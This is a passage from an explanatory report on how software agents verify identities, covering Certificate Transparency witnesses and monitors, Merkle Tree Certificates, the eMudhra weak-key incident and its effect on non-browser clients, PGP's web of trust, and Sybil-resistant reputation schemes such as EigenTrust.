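Witnesses solve the problem without involving users. A witness is an independent party that stores the size and root of the last checkpoint it signed for each log. When the log grows, the operator sends the witness the new checkpoint and a consistency proof, and the witness countersigns only if the new tree extends the old one. An honest witness can therefore follow only one version of a log. A witness needs few resources because it stores very little and doesn't need to read the entries. Software accepts a checkpoint only if enough witnesses have signed it.

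The number of signatures the software requires affects how many dishonest witnesses an attacker needs. If the software requires signatures from q of n witnesses, any two groups of q witnesses share at least 2q − n members. Two conflicting versions of the log can both gather enough signatures only if all the shared members sign both, which an honest witness never does. An attacker therefore needs at least three dishonest witnesses if the software requires four signatures out of five. If only two are required, the attacker needs none, because it can show one version to two witnesses and the other version to two more.

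A witness that never reads the entries can't tell whether the operator is publishing all of them. The operator could add a false certificate, get the checkpoint countersigned and then refuse to let anyone download that entry, perhaps blaming a technical fault. Monitors would know which position was missing an entry but not what the entry contained. A mirror costs more to run but prevents this. It does the same consistency check as a witness, but it also keeps and serves a full copy of the log, and it signs only what it has received.

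### Who reads the logs

Public logs expose bad certificates only if somebody checks them. The original design assumed that domain owners could do this themselves, but the volume of data soon made that unrealistic. Li, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *The Invisible Side of Certificate Transparency*, calculated that in 2018 a domain owner would have had to download and process about 5 million records, or 28 gigabytes, a day, even when following the smallest sufficient set of logs. Slides from the security conference NDSS (2024) put the load at 15 million entries and about 85 gigabytes a day. Few companies would do that to protect one website, so most depend on outside monitors, which let them search for a domain or subscribe to alerts.

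Li and colleagues also tested those monitors. They searched five services for every certificate covering each of 6,000 websites, which were the 1,000 most popular and 5,000 chosen at random from the top million. Nearly all of the searches took place on a single day in October 2018 and involved about 3 million certificates. None of the five services returned complete results for every website, and for some websites even their combined results were probably incomplete.

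Sun, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Certificate Transparency Revisited*, report that 12.6% to 52.3% of the relevant certificates were missing in that earlier research. They then built a tool that sends the same query to six monitors, combines the answers and looks for certificates that one monitor has and another lacks. A 52-day trial in early 2020 and follow-up experiments covered about 6,000 domains and 8.26 million certificates and revealed 14 likely flaws in the monitors.

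One of those flaws would have been easy to exploit. Domain names are not case-sensitive, but one service, Entrust Search, treated them as if they were. An attacker could have requested a certificate for "WwW.fAceBOoK.cOm", which a browser would accept for Facebook's site, and a search for "www.facebook.com" would not have found it.

These figures are old. The researchers reported the flaws to the services, so some of the gaps have probably closed, and others may have opened as the logs grew. At least two of the twelve monitors that Sun and colleagues list, including Google's, had stopped operating by the time they published. But the structural problem they describe remains. Auditors check the logs, and the logs expose authorities that issue bad certificates, but nothing in CT checks the monitors. A domain owner who gets an empty result can't easily tell whether there are no bad certificates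 or the service missed one. Using two or three services helps because they tend to miss different certificates.

It is also unclear how many domain owners watch the logs at all. Both studies measured what the monitors returned, not who was using them. Durumeric lists among CT's weaknesses that it produces a huge amount of data which people don't necessarily analyse. Even experts can miss bad certificates. Cloudflare, which offers its own monitoring service, failed to notice Fina CA's unauthorised certificates for Cloudflare's DNS service, although they were in the public logs. The company said this was partly because its system did not send alerts about certificates for numeric addresses.

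Large companies with security teams probably benefit most from CT, along with researchers and browser makers who search the logs on everyone's behalf. A small supplier that has never heard of CT gets some protection too, since an attacker can't know who is checking the logs. But if nobody is checking, a false certificate in the supplier's name could go unnoticed until it expires.

### Merkle Tree Certificates

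CT was added to an existing system, so issuing a certificate and logging it are separate steps. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), a draft that an IETF working group is developing into a standard, describes a new design that combines them. A proof that the certificate is in the authority's log replaces the authority's signature on the individual certificate.

The pressure for this change came from quantum computers. Most certificates today rely on signatures that a large enough quantum computer could forge by working out the private key from the public one. No such machine is publicly known, but estimates of how large it must be are becoming specific. *Get Ready for Seven-Day Certificates*, a newsletter issue by Ristić (2026), lists an estimate from the manufacturer IonQ that a machine with 19,397 physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, would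 need about 26 days for each attempt at breaking a 256-bit elliptic-curve key.

Replacement signatures that should resist quantum computers exist, but they are far bigger. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (DeBlasio, 2025) compares P-256, a common choice today, with ML-DSA-44, one of the replacements. A public key grows from 64 bytes to 1,312 and a signature from 64 bytes to 2,420. A website certificate needs at least three signatures, one from the authority and one on each of two log timestamps, and these three would grow from a total of 192 bytes to 7,260. Every new connection would carry the extra data, and each log entry would become about 8.3 times as large.

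The number of log entries is also rising, because certificates expire sooner. In June 2025, all authorities together issued about 444,000 certificates an hour. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that a single large authority would issue about 4.4 million an hour if certificates lasted seven days and websites renewed them three-quarters of the way through.

In the new design, each authority keeps its own log. After checking that the supplier controls its domain, the authority adds an entry with the domain name, the dates and a hash of the supplier's public key. Every few seconds, it certifies all the entries so far by signing a checkpoint that covers them. It then sends the new state of the log to witnesses or mirrors, which check it and add their own signatures. One round of signatures can cover thousands of certificates.

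The supplier can then get two kinds of certificate. The first is available almost immediately and contains an inclusion proof along with signatures from the authority and the witnesses or mirrors. Benjamin and colleagues call it a standalone certificate. The other has no signatures at all and depends on landmarks, which work as follows:

1. About once an hour, the authority marks its latest checkpoint as a landmark.
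2. The browser maker confirms that enough independent parties have seen the same log. It then sends browsers one or two hashes that cover everything logged since the previous landmark.
3. The supplier's server gets an inclusion proof that connects its certificate to one of those hashes.
4. When a browser connects, it indicates which landmarks it has. If it has the right one, the server sends the certificate with only the proof. Otherwise it sends the standalone certificate.

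If certificates last seven days and the authority sets a landmark every hour, the browser may need up to 169 landmarks at once. At two 32-byte hashes per landmark, it stores only 10,816 bytes per authority. If the authority issues 4.4 million certificates an hour, the proof in a landmark certificate needs 23 hashes. A standalone certificate's proof needs only about 12 because it covers just the last couple of seconds, but Chrome's rules also require at least two signatures. The table leaves out the server's public key and its signature on the connection, which every kind of certificate needs.

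| Proof that the certificate is genuine and logged | Size |
|---|---|
| Three P-256 signatures, as today | 192 bytes |
| Three ML-DSA-44 signatures | 7,260 bytes |
| Standalone certificate: 12 hashes, two ML-DSA-44 signatures | 5,224 bytes |
| Landmark certificate: 23 hashes, no signatures | 736 bytes |

Most of the reduction in certificate size comes from landmarks, so it benefits software that receives frequent updates. A program without that update service would have to accept the larger certificates.

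The design also fixes some weaknesses of CT. Browsers check a proof that the entry is in the log instead of a promise to add it, and the merge delay disappears. Monitors need to read each entry only once, because all mirrors of a log hold the same entries. Browsers can also revoke a certificate without knowing its contents. Each certificate's serial number gives its position in the log, so a browser maker can block a range of positions if an authority refuses to reveal what is there.

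An authority deceived by an attacker can still issue a bad certificate. It will log that certificate like any other, and someone has to notice it. A certificate cannot be issued without a tree, but the tree is reliably public only if the software checking the certificate requires signatures from independent parties. The draft also lets software accept the authority's signature alone. Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) therefore overstates the design's guarantee when it describes issuing a certificate outside a public tree as impossible.

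Cloudflare and Google have been testing the idea on real traffic. Valenta's *MTC experiment early results*, from early 2026, describes a trial with 1,000 domains on Cloudflare's network and half of Chrome Beta users, starting with version 146 of that preview browser. Cloudflare set a landmark every hour and issued certificates that lasted seven days. The largest proof was 512 bytes, or 16 hashes, compared with an expected 700 to 800 bytes at the scale of the whole web.

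The median connection took 105 milliseconds to set up, about 9% less than the 116 milliseconds with ordinary certificates. The slowest tenth of connections took at least 348 milliseconds, down from 380. Valenta expects a larger gain over quantum-resistant signatures. Normally between 0.5% and 1.5% of browsers had out-of-date landmarks.

The trial tested speed and practicality more than security. Cloudflare is not a publicly trusted authority, so each experimental certificate had to match an ordinary one that Chrome would have accepted anyway. The trial used only landmark certificates and today's signature algorithms. According to DeBlasio's plan, no outside witnesses or mirrors took part, so the safeguards against split views remain largely untested at this scale.

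Google has nevertheless committed Chrome to the new design. It has no immediate plan to accept traditional quantum-resistant certificates from public authorities. In the first quarter of 2027, it intends to invite organisations that already run CT logs to issue the first public Merkle Tree Certificates. In the third quarter, it plans to let more authorities into a separate root store for quantum-resistant certificates. The existing root store will continue alongside it. Ristić expects the new certificates to be in production by the end of 2027, and reports that Apple has announced a seven-day limit on their validity.

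Chrome has also published rules for a test version, which require a standalone certificate to have at least two signatures, one from the authority and one from a recognised mirror. Clements (2026), in *Chrome MTC Testing and Validation Trust Store*, says the production rules will require the same. This is weaker than CT in one respect, because hiding a certificate from monitors today takes a dishonest authority and two dishonest logs, but under the new rule it might take only a dishonest authority and one dishonest mirror. Chrome plans to watch the mirrors continuously, which should make this riskier for the attacker, but users would again be relying on Google to notice.

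### The costs of publicity

Public logs also help attackers. Anyone can read them, so a company that gets a certificate for an internal server makes the server's name public. A name such as "payroll-test.supplier.com" reveals what the server is for, and other names reveal what software a server runs. Laurie and colleagues warn that attackers can use these names to find targets that would otherwise be hard to discover. Test servers are particularly exposed, since companies often protect them less carefully than public ones and may assume that nobody knows they exist.

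The IETF considered ways to hide such names. An early draft of the second version of its *Certificate Transparency* had a section on private domain labels that included blanking out part of a name in the log, but the published version left this out. Redaction would have made the system less effective at its main purpose, because a domain owner who sees a certificate for "(hidden).supplier.com" can't easily tell whether it is one of the company's own.

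A company cannot remove a name from a log. Removing an entry would break the tree, and someone may already have copied the entry. Merkle Tree Certificates let authorities stop serving old entries, and Chrome's test rules require entries to stay available for only 14 days after a certificate expires. This keeps the logs small, but it gives monitors less time to check entries and does not remove existing copies.

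A company can keep the names of its internal servers out of public logs by running a private certificate authority, if it controls all the software that connects to those servers. Otherwise it can get a wildcard certificate for "*.supplier.com", so that the log shows the wildcard instead of individual server names. But that certificate is valid for every server directly under the domain, so anyone who steals its key from a neglected test machine can also impersonate the server that sends the invoices.

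## Why software outside the browser is less protected

Public logs, block lists and Google's decisions about authorities protect people who use a browser, but many agents don't use one. Their tools connect through libraries in languages such as Python or Go. Coding agents also run command-line programs such as curl, which fetches web addresses, and git, which downloads source code. These libraries and programs also check certificates, but less thoroughly than browsers do. The difference became serious in October 2026, when a researcher showed that eight private keys belonging to one certificate authority were small enough to guess.

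### What a typical client checks

By default, most software outside the browser accepts the root certificates in a file on disk and doesn't check revocation or Certificate Transparency (CT), according to the security researcher Helme (2026) in *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds*. The timestamps from the CT logs are usually inside the certificate, so the program receives this evidence but ignores it.

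| Check | Up-to-date Chrome or Firefox | Typical library or command-line tool |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures, name and dates | Yes | Yes |
| Root list | The browser maker updates it | A file on disk or a copy inside the program |
| Revoked intermediates | Block list from the browser maker | Not by default |
| CT timestamps | Required | Ignored |
| Partial restrictions on an authority | Yes | Usually lost |

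A browser can keep trusting a certificate authority while limiting which of its certificates it accepts. Chromium's *Certificate Blocklist*, part of the open-source project behind Chrome, records one such limit from 2014, imposed after a subordinate of India's state authority wrongly issued an unknown number of certificates. The subordinate lost its own certificate, and Chromium limited the parent authority to some of the domains under India's country ending. A plain file of root certificates usually can't include such a limit, so a program that relies on the file accepts the authority for every domain or not at all.

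Many of these files are copies of the list that Mozilla maintains for Firefox. A copy records which authorities Mozilla trusted on a certain date, but it doesn't include the block list or the CT requirement that Firefox also applies. One machine can hold several copies of different ages, such as one from the operating system, one in the Python package certifi and one inside pip, Python's package installer.

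An agent that drives an up-to-date copy of Chrome or Firefox should get the protections in the middle column. But automation tools often install their own build of a browser, so the agent's maker should confirm that this build enforces CT and receives block lists. Some developers switch off certificate errors for testing and may forget to switch them back on. Even a properly configured browser doesn't protect connections the agent makes through other software, such as when it downloads a file with curl or calls a payment API through a Python library.

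### Eight private keys that anyone could guess

eMudhra was one of the few Indian certificate authorities that the main browsers accepted. On 30 April 2025 it created eight intermediate keys, six for issuing website certificates and two for certificates that developers use to sign software. In May another authority, Sectigo, signed certificates for the same eight keys, which linked them to one of its own roots.

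The keys used an elliptic curve called P-384. The private key is a number d, and the public key is

Q = d × G

The point G comes from the published standard and is the same for every P-384 key. Multiplication here means repeated addition, using a special rule for adding points, so 3 × G is G + G + G. Computing Q from d is easy, but finding d from Q is infeasible if d is a random 384-bit number, because there are about 10^115 possibilities. eMudhra's eight values of d were 4, 56, 66, 115, 155, 156, 230 and 237. To find one, an attacker only had to compute 1 × G, 2 × G, 3 × G and so on until the result matched the public key in the certificate, which takes at most 255 steps. Helme recovered all eight on a laptop in less than a second.

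The public keys were valid points on the curve and passed every routine format check. eMudhra (2026) states that it generated strong keys in certified hardware modules, but that wrapping and unwrapping them (encrypting them for transfer, then decrypting them) produced a second, weak set. The company published the weak set, and independent auditors missed the problem in two rounds of audits.

In an early comment, quoted in Hochstein's *Quick thoughts about the eMudhra incident* (2026), eMudhra blamed a flaw in the script used that day. The company had hired the accounting firm KPMG to review the incident, but the full explanation was still outstanding in early November. Mozilla's public ticket for the case, *eMudhra* (2026), was still open on 10 November.

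An attacker with one of the six website keys could sign a certificate for any domain, including the supplier's real one. The attacker would also have to intercept the connection, for instance by planting a false DNS answer. The payment agent would then see the correct address and a valid chain of signatures leading to an accepted root. Unlike the country-domain hijackers, the attacker would not have to pass a domain check, because no authority would be involved.

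On 17 October 2026 a researcher called Wayne reported the keys to eMudhra and the browser makers. As proof, Wayne used each of the eight private keys to sign the message "We have a problem here - Wayne". Anyone could verify the signatures with the public keys in eMudhra's certificates, so Wayne didn't have to forge a website's certificate. The files are on a website about the incident, *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026).

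Mozilla received the report at 20:06 UTC and finished blocking the certificates in Firefox at 22:59, as Jackson of Mozilla wrote in *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates*. Firefox downloads its block list separately, so users didn't have to update or restart the browser. Chrome blocked the certificates the same day. eMudhra revoked them on 18 October, and Apple began blocking them on the 19th and Microsoft on the 20th. Within days, eMudhra announced it was leaving the public website certificate business, as Greig reported in *Indian tech company eMudhra announces withdrawal from certificate business after security incident* (2026).

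### The long tail

Revocation did not protect programs that never check for it. Go, a language used for many servers and command-line tools, verifies certificates with its own code, which checks neither revocation nor the browsers' block lists, as The Hacker News explained in *Go Issues Emergency Update Blocking Eight CA Keys Over Undisclosed Security Concerns* (2026). The only way to block the keys for every Go program was to publish a new version of the language.

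An outside researcher alerted Go's security team at 11:45 Pacific time on 19 October. The team had a patch by 14:00 and announced the release at 19:13 (20 October in UTC). According to the Go team's *Our Response To The eMudhra Key Disclosure Incident*, this was the team's first use of its "URGENT" procedure, which skips the usual advance notice. The announcement mentioned only "specific security concerns", to give other defenders time before attackers worked out the flaw.

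The patch blocks the eight public keys rather than particular certificates, so it also covers the copies that Sectigo signed. But a Go program contains the verification code from the Go version used to build it, so it stays exposed until its developer rebuilds it with the new release and its users install the result.

Each of the other copies of a root list needed its own update. *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* lists separate fixes for several versions of Linux and for certifi, pip, Node.js, Rust libraries and Electron. Fixes for the FreeBSD operating system and the JavaScript runtime Bun were still pending a few days after the report.

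On Macs, Apple's block protected Safari users, but the copies of curl, git and Python that come with Apple's software read a separate root file and ignore both the block and revocation. Apple acknowledged this on a support page that Tsai quotes in a blog post, also titled *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026). Apple promised to correct the file in a future update and explained how to edit it by hand in the meantime. The news site anoni.net had found no fix as of 2 November, two weeks after the block, according to *Aftermath of the eMudhra weak private keys, and macOS command-line tools* (2026).

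Filippo Valsorda, who helps maintain Go's cryptography, expected "a massive cleanup job, bigger than Heartbleed", a flaw found in 2014 in software that secures much of the web. In the interview, which Tsai also quotes, Valsorda pointed to forgotten Linux machines, household devices, containers, and abandoned tools with their own root lists. A container packages a program with the files it needs, often including a root list. Companies commonly run agents and tool servers in containers, and a container built in September 2026 keeps that month's root list until someone rebuilds it.

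Mozilla removed eMudhra's root from the list that other software copies, because some of that software can't block individual intermediates. This also made some legitimate servers unreachable, since their certificates came from the root's other, sound intermediates. eMudhra counted about 30,800 certificates in the affected hierarchy, all belonging to one group of customers in the United States.

A second eMudhra root had no known weakness, but the company was leaving the business. Chrome and Firefox arranged to reject certificates from this root if their log timestamps were later than 16 November, and to keep accepting older ones. A client that ignores timestamps can't apply this rule, so whoever maintains its root list has to either keep the root without a cut-off date or remove it and reject the older certificates too. Apple removed the root on 30 November.

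### What the logs can and cannot rule out

The keys were accessible to anyone for over 17 months before the report. During that time, revocation checks and block lists would not have helped, because nobody had revoked or blocked anything. Of the extra checks that browsers make, only CT could have helped.

The public logs contain no certificates issued under these keys in that period. To fool a browser that enforces CT, an attacker would have needed timestamps from at least two logs, and the forged certificate would then have appeared in those logs. *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* therefore concludes that Chrome, Edge, Firefox and Safari could not have been attacked. Strictly, an attacker could have logged a forged certificate and used it until somebody noticed, as the country-domain hijackers did, but the absence of such certificates from the logs is good evidence that nobody did this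 with eMudhra's keys.

Public CT logs provide no evidence about attacks on curl, Python or Go, because an attacker targeting those programs had no reason to log the certificate and a good reason not to. eMudhra has stated that the eight intermediates never issued a certificate to a website. The public CT records support this as far as the company's own conduct is concerned, but a stranger who had worked out an intermediate's key could have issued any number of certificates without eMudhra knowing or the logs recording them. If someone used one to intercept a payment agent's connection in 2025, the only trace is probably in the agent's own records, and only if its software saved the certificates it received.

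### Browsers and other software move apart

The rules for the two kinds of software are also diverging. In February 2025 Chrome announced that from 15 June 2026 it would accept only roots used solely to identify web servers. This ended a common use of public certificates, in which the client also presents one so the server can tell who is connecting. An agent could have identified itself to a service this way. *Web PKI Ditches TLS Client Authentication* (Ristić, 2025) reports that DigiCert and Sectigo stopped issuing such client certificates in October 2025 and that Let's Encrypt planned to follow in February 2026. *The clientAuth EKU Is Gone from Public TLS Intermediates* warns that an automatic renewal can succeed but return a certificate without the client permission, so the operator learns of the problem only when a connection fails.

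Separating roots by purpose makes sense because a weakness in certificates meant for one use can otherwise spread to others. In 2012 the makers of the Flame malware exploited a flaw in certificates for a Microsoft remote-access product to sign fake Windows updates. Separate roots also let Chrome tighten its rules without waiting for companies that use certificates for something else.

But Ristić expects authorities to set up new roots for everyone else, outside Chrome's store. Browser makers require certificates to be logged, but the CA/Browser Forum's Baseline Requirements do not, so certificates issued under the new roots may not have to be logged. Criminals would then look for certificates that never appear in a log, and connections between programs could become less secure while browsers stayed safe. Ristić therefore argues for a public root programme whose decisions operating systems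 and programming libraries could reuse, and which would be influential enough to require certificates to be logged.

The eMudhra case strengthens this argument, since so many projects had to publish their own fixes. Mozilla's list already serves as a shared root list in practice, but Jackson told other maintainers in the announcement that Mozilla could not advise them on the right response for their particular projects. A new programme would have to do more than require authorities to log, because someone who has guessed an authority's key can issue certificates without logging them. The protection comes from clients that reject unlogged certificates, so the programme would also need to supply the code and the list of accepted logs that make this practical.

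### What an agent's maker can do

Enforcing CT in the client would have made an agent reject unlogged forgeries even before anyone reported eMudhra's weak keys. Checking a few extra signatures takes very little computing time, but maintenance is a larger burden because logs open and close, and a client with an old list of logs will start to reject honest services. Some legitimate services also use unlogged certificates, often for internal systems, and the maker has to allow exceptions for these without letting the agent grant one to any site that asks.

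A maker can instead pass the decision to the operating system's verifier, as Go does on macOS and Windows. The agent then gets the system's blocks without being rebuilt. Linux, which most servers and containers run, has no equivalent, so the same agent may accept a certificate on one machine and reject it on another. Apple and Microsoft blocked eMudhra's keys two to three days later than Firefox, and a system verifier doesn't necessarily require CT for every program.

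A shorter root list also protects an agent before anyone discovers a problem. It excludes some honest services, but that matters little to an agent that deals with a dozen known suppliers. An agent that trusted neither eMudhra nor the Sectigo root in question would have rejected certificates made with the weak keys all along. But authorities sign one another's keys, so a short list is less reliable than it looks. An agent that had dropped eMudhra but kept that Sectigo root would still have accepted the forgeries.

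Quick updates limit the damage after someone finds a problem. To make them, an operator needs an inventory of every root list in the agent's containers, languages and tools, and a way to rebuild and test everything within hours. A rushed update can break working connections, as the removal of eMudhra's root did. To find programs that still need an update, an operator can connect each program to the test addresses on *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise*, which use the compromised keys. The chains through eMudhra's root and Sectigo's have separate addresses, and a program is safe from these keys only if it reports a certificate error for both.

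## Webs of trust, reputation scores and fake identities

People can vouch for one another's keys instead of relying on certificate authorities. Phil Zimmermann's PGP, an encryption program from the early 1990s, popularized this idea. OpenPGP, the standard based on PGP, and GnuPG, a free program that implements it, still support vouching. Newer systems apply the idea to conduct by collecting ratings from customers or other agents, which could help the payment agent judge whether the supplier is honest. Vouching and rating are both vulnerable to the Sybil attack, in which one person creates many identities that support each other.

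### How PGP's web of trust works

Suppose Alice meets Blake in person, checks that she has the right key for Blake and signs it with her own. She now knows the key is genuine, which GnuPG calls "validity". Blake may still sign other people's keys without checking them carefully, so Alice separately records how far she trusts Blake to check them. GnuPG calls this "trust" in the key's owner, and it can be unknown, none, marginal or full.

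The classic rule, as GnuPG's *Validating other keys on your public keyring* gives it, accepts a key as valid if it meets two conditions:

1. Alice has signed it herself, or one fully trusted owner has, or three marginally trusted owners have. The signers' own keys must also be valid.
2. The chain of signatures from the key back to Alice's own key has at most five steps.

If Alice trusts Blake and Dharma marginally and both have signed Chloe's key, the key is one signature short of being valid. If Alice decides to trust Dharma fully, Chloe's key becomes valid immediately. Chloe's signatures on other keys still don't help validate them until Alice also decides how far to trust Chloe as a signer.

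The root of trust is Alice's own key. Every user therefore has a different root, and two users can reach different conclusions about the same key without either making a mistake. GnuPG also keeps the trust settings private, so a newcomer can't copy them from someone with more experience. An agent would need its operator to provide these settings.

### Why the web stayed small

Ulrich, Holz and colleagues (2011), in *Investigating the OpenPGP Web of Trust*, analysed a copy of the public key servers from December 2009. It held 2.7 million keys, but only 325,410 valid ones had a signature linking them to another key. The largest group in which every key had a chain of signatures to every other contained about 45,000 keys, less than 2% of the total. No key in this group could reach more than 40,100 others within five steps. Most keys in the group had only one or two signatures, so the rule about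 three marginal signers could never apply to them. Pennock (2013), in *Size of the PGP userbase?*, reported that the group had grown to only about 53,000 keys four years later.

The web grew slowly because it took users so much effort. GnuPG's *Building your web of trust* calls the difficulties social rather than technical and recommends "key signing parties", where people meet to check and sign each other's keys. Some organisations took over part of the work. The German publisher Heise had signed 23,813 keys by the end of 2009, in effect acting as a certificate authority within the web. Hansen (2026), in *Questions about web of trust, new keys*, suggests that the most common real use today is probably a company signing all its employees' keys so that they can recognise one another. This works well, but it makes the company a small certificate authority.

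The manual work does protect users. An attacker can create a thousand keys and use them to sign a false key in the supplier's name, but as Ulrich and colleagues point out, those signatures have no effect unless Alice chooses to trust the signers. She is unlikely to trust strangers.

Automation can remove this protection. Jägenstedt (2013), in *How to find and verify a trust path?*, asked about giving marginal trust to every key in the world and requiring signatures from n of them, so that an attacker would have to deceive n people. Daniel Kahn Gillmor, an OpenPGP developer, replied that one person can hold many keys. An agent that automatically gave every stranger a little trust would make the same mistake.

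### The 2019 flooding of the key servers

OpenPGP users looked up keys on a worldwide network of key servers. In the early 1990s, the network's designers worried that governments would force operators to replace people's keys, so they decided that the servers would never delete anything. The servers regularly compared their contents, and any server that had lost an entry got it back from the others. Anyone could attach a signature to anyone else's key without permission.

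In the last week of June 2019, unknown attackers attached junk signatures to the keys of Gillmor and Robert J. Hansen, a long-standing GnuPG contributor. Gillmor's *OpenPGP Certificate Flooding* reports about 55,000 on one of his keys. Hansen's key had almost 150,000, close to the most the keyservers could handle. GnuPG became unusable when it processed such a key. Checking Gillmor's signature on a software release took 145 seconds of processor time instead of less than one.

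The attackers hadn't forged anything, and no one had to trust the junk signatures for the attack to work. Hansen was most worried about Linux systems, which use OpenPGP to check software updates. If someone flooded a distributor's key, administrators who refreshed their copy of it could no longer install updates.

Hansen concluded that the network could not be saved and recommended a new server, keys.openpgp.org. It solves the problem by not distributing other people's signatures, so the web of trust can't spread through it. It publishes the name and email address on a key only after the address's owner confirms them, so the server's operator becomes a new root of trust for anyone who relies on that check. *OpenPGP flooding attack mitigations* (2019) advised people to get keys from the website of the recipient's email domain instead. But software fetches those keys over an ordinary secure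 web connection, so this method depends on certificate authorities again.

Certificate Transparency logs can't delete entries either, but unlike the key servers, they accept only certificates that lead back to a recognised authority. By 2019 the key server software was so hard to understand that nobody felt qualified to overhaul it.

### Three other ways to check a key

SSH, a program for logging in to remote machines, can store a server's key from the first connection and warn the user if it changes. The first connection becomes the root of trust, so if an attacker intercepts it, SSH stores the attacker's key as the genuine one. This method doesn't help the payment agent when it first connects to the supplier. It can help later, but only if all copies of the agent share one record of known keys. Otherwise, each copy has to make its own first connection. Websites also replace their keys routinely,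 so the operator needs a way to tell a normal replacement from an attack.

Another approach is to ask observers elsewhere on the network which key they see. In Perspectives, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University presented in 2008, servers called notaries regularly recorded websites' keys. An attacker close to the user could show the user a false key but would have trouble showing it to all the notaries. Moxie Marlinspike's Convergence, a Firefox add-on from 2011, let users choose their own notaries and hid from each notary which user was asking about which site. Neither system was widely adopted. In both systems, the root of trust was the list of notaries. Most people never change such a list, so whoever chose the default would have had much of the power that browser makers have now.

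DANE, which the Internet Engineering Task Force published in 2012, lets the supplier put a hash of its key or certificate in the DNS. DNSSEC, a system of signatures, protects the record. For example, the key for the top of the DNS signs the key for .com, and the .com registry signs the key for the supplier's domain. The root of trust is the key at the top, which ICANN manages. A registry can vouch only for names under its own ending, whereas almost any certificate authority can vouch for any name. But attackers who took over a registry, as in the country-domain hijacks of 2026, could probably replace the signed records too. The main browsers never adopted DANE, though many mail servers use it and some proposed agent registries build on it.

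### Scoring behaviour

All these methods connect a key to a name. Whether the supplier usually delivers what it bills for is a different question, and a common way to answer it is to count past outcomes. In 2002 Audun Jøsang and Roslan Ismail proposed the beta reputation score. For a service with r good reports and s bad ones, it is

(r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

The formula comes from assuming that before any reports arrive, every rate of good behaviour between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The score is the average rate after taking the reports into account. A service with no reports gets 1/2, and one with 9 good reports and 1 bad one gets 10/12, or 0.83. If its owner adds 90 fake good reports, the score rises to 100/102, or 0.98. A competitor could instead add 90 fake complaints to the original ten reports and push the score down to 10/102, or about 0.10.

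The arithmetic is correct, but it treats each report as an independent observation of the service, and fake reports aren't observations of it at all. Enough fake good reports can hide almost any bad record. For example, a service with 50 complaints and no praise needs 458 of them to reach a score of 0.9.

A dishonest service can also raise its score without fake praise, by abandoning its identity and registering again. With 1 good report and 9 bad ones, its score is 2/12, or 0.17, but a new identity starts at 0.5. A system can prevent this by giving newcomers a very low score, but honest newcomers then have trouble getting their first customers.

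### EigenTrust and its chosen few

A natural improvement is to give more weight to ratings from accounts that are themselves well rated. EigenTrust, which Sepandar Kamvar, Mario Schlosser and Hector Garcia-Molina designed for file-sharing networks in 2003, does this with the equation

t = (1 − a) Cᵀ t + a p

Here t is the list of everyone's scores, which add up to 1. Each row of the table C shows how one account divides its trust among the others. Cᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped, so multiplying by it adds up the trust each account receives. The list p gives a share to a few accounts that the designers trust in advance. The number a, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the total comes directly from p. A computer can start with t = p and apply the equation repeatedly until the scores stop changing.

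Take three honest accounts, A, B and C, and two fakes, X and Y. The designers trust only A in advance, and a is 0.2. A divides its trust equally between B and C, B trusts A, and C trusts B. X and Y trust only each other. The equations for the honest accounts are

A = 0.8 × B + 0.2

B = 0.8 × (A/2 + C)

C = 0.8 × A/2

The first column of scores below shows the solution. The fakes score zero because no trust reaches them. In the other two columns, C has mistakenly given half its trust to X.

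| Account | Nobody honest trusts X | C trusts X, X rates nobody | C trusts X, X and Y trust each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| B | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| X | 0 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Y | 0 | 0 | 0.13 |

With one fake partner, Y, X doubles its score and overtakes C, the account it fooled. (When X rates nobody, EigenTrust passes X's trust back to the accounts in p.) X and Y together hold 0.29 of all trust. More fake accounts would not raise the group's total, because trust can enter the group only through C's mistaken rating.

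This limit depends on p. If the designers divided p equally among all accounts, an attacker with 97 fakes in a network with three honest accounts could get 97% of the total score without fooling any of their owners. EigenTrust resists fakes because someone has chosen accounts to trust in advance, so p is a root of trust, like a browser's list of certificate authorities.

### What the proofs about fake identities assume

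John Douceur of Microsoft Research named the Sybil attack, in which one attacker poses as many participants, in 2002 and proved how hard it is to prevent. In Douceur's model, participants know each other only through messages, with no passports or earlier meetings. They could ask every newcomer to solve a difficult computing puzzle, but an attacker with ten times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can pass as ten newcomers. If newcomers don't all have to solve their puzzles at the same time, the attacker can reuse the same machines to create as many identities as it likes. Vouching doesn't solve the problem either. If the word of q existing members is enough to admit a newcomer, an attacker who controls q members can admit any number of fakes.

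Douceur concluded that without a central authority to certify identities, the attack is always possible unless everyone has similar resources and carries out the tests together. Neither condition is realistic on the open internet. But the proof concerns how many identities an attacker can create, so it doesn't rule out a system in which extra identities bring little benefit.

Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved in 2005 that no symmetric reputation system can resist Sybil attacks, apart from trivial ones such as one that gives everyone the same score. A system is symmetric if its scores depend only on the pattern of ratings and not on who the accounts are. An attacker can copy the entire network using fake accounts that rate each other in the same way. The copy contains a twin of the best-rated account, and a symmetric system has to give both the same score.

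The proof assumes that fake accounts and ratings are free and unlimited. A system can avoid its conclusion by measuring trust from one particular account, because the attacker can't copy that account's position. Cheng and Friedman showed that some such methods prevent an attacker from raising its score with fakes. But choosing a starting account isn't always enough. Under EigenTrust, X doubled its score even though A was the only account trusted in advance.

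AI agents make these assumptions more realistic. Someone running 1,000 convincing fake customers once had to write their reviews and keep their stories consistent. Language models can now do this cheaply, and fake agents can make small real purchases from each other to build a believable history. A new identity is also no longer very suspicious, because honest operators create agents on demand.

### ERC-8004, a reputation system on a blockchain

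A public blockchain shows what happens when identities and ratings cost almost nothing. Ethereum is a shared database that many computers keep in agreement, and it also runs small programs called smart contracts. Anyone who pays a fee can write to it. In August 2025 De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, proposed a standard for agents that want to deal with strangers. It went live on Ethereum in January 2026 and has three parts:

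- The identity registry gives an agent a number and a link to a file that describes it and lists its addresses.
- The reputation registry stores ratings from clients.
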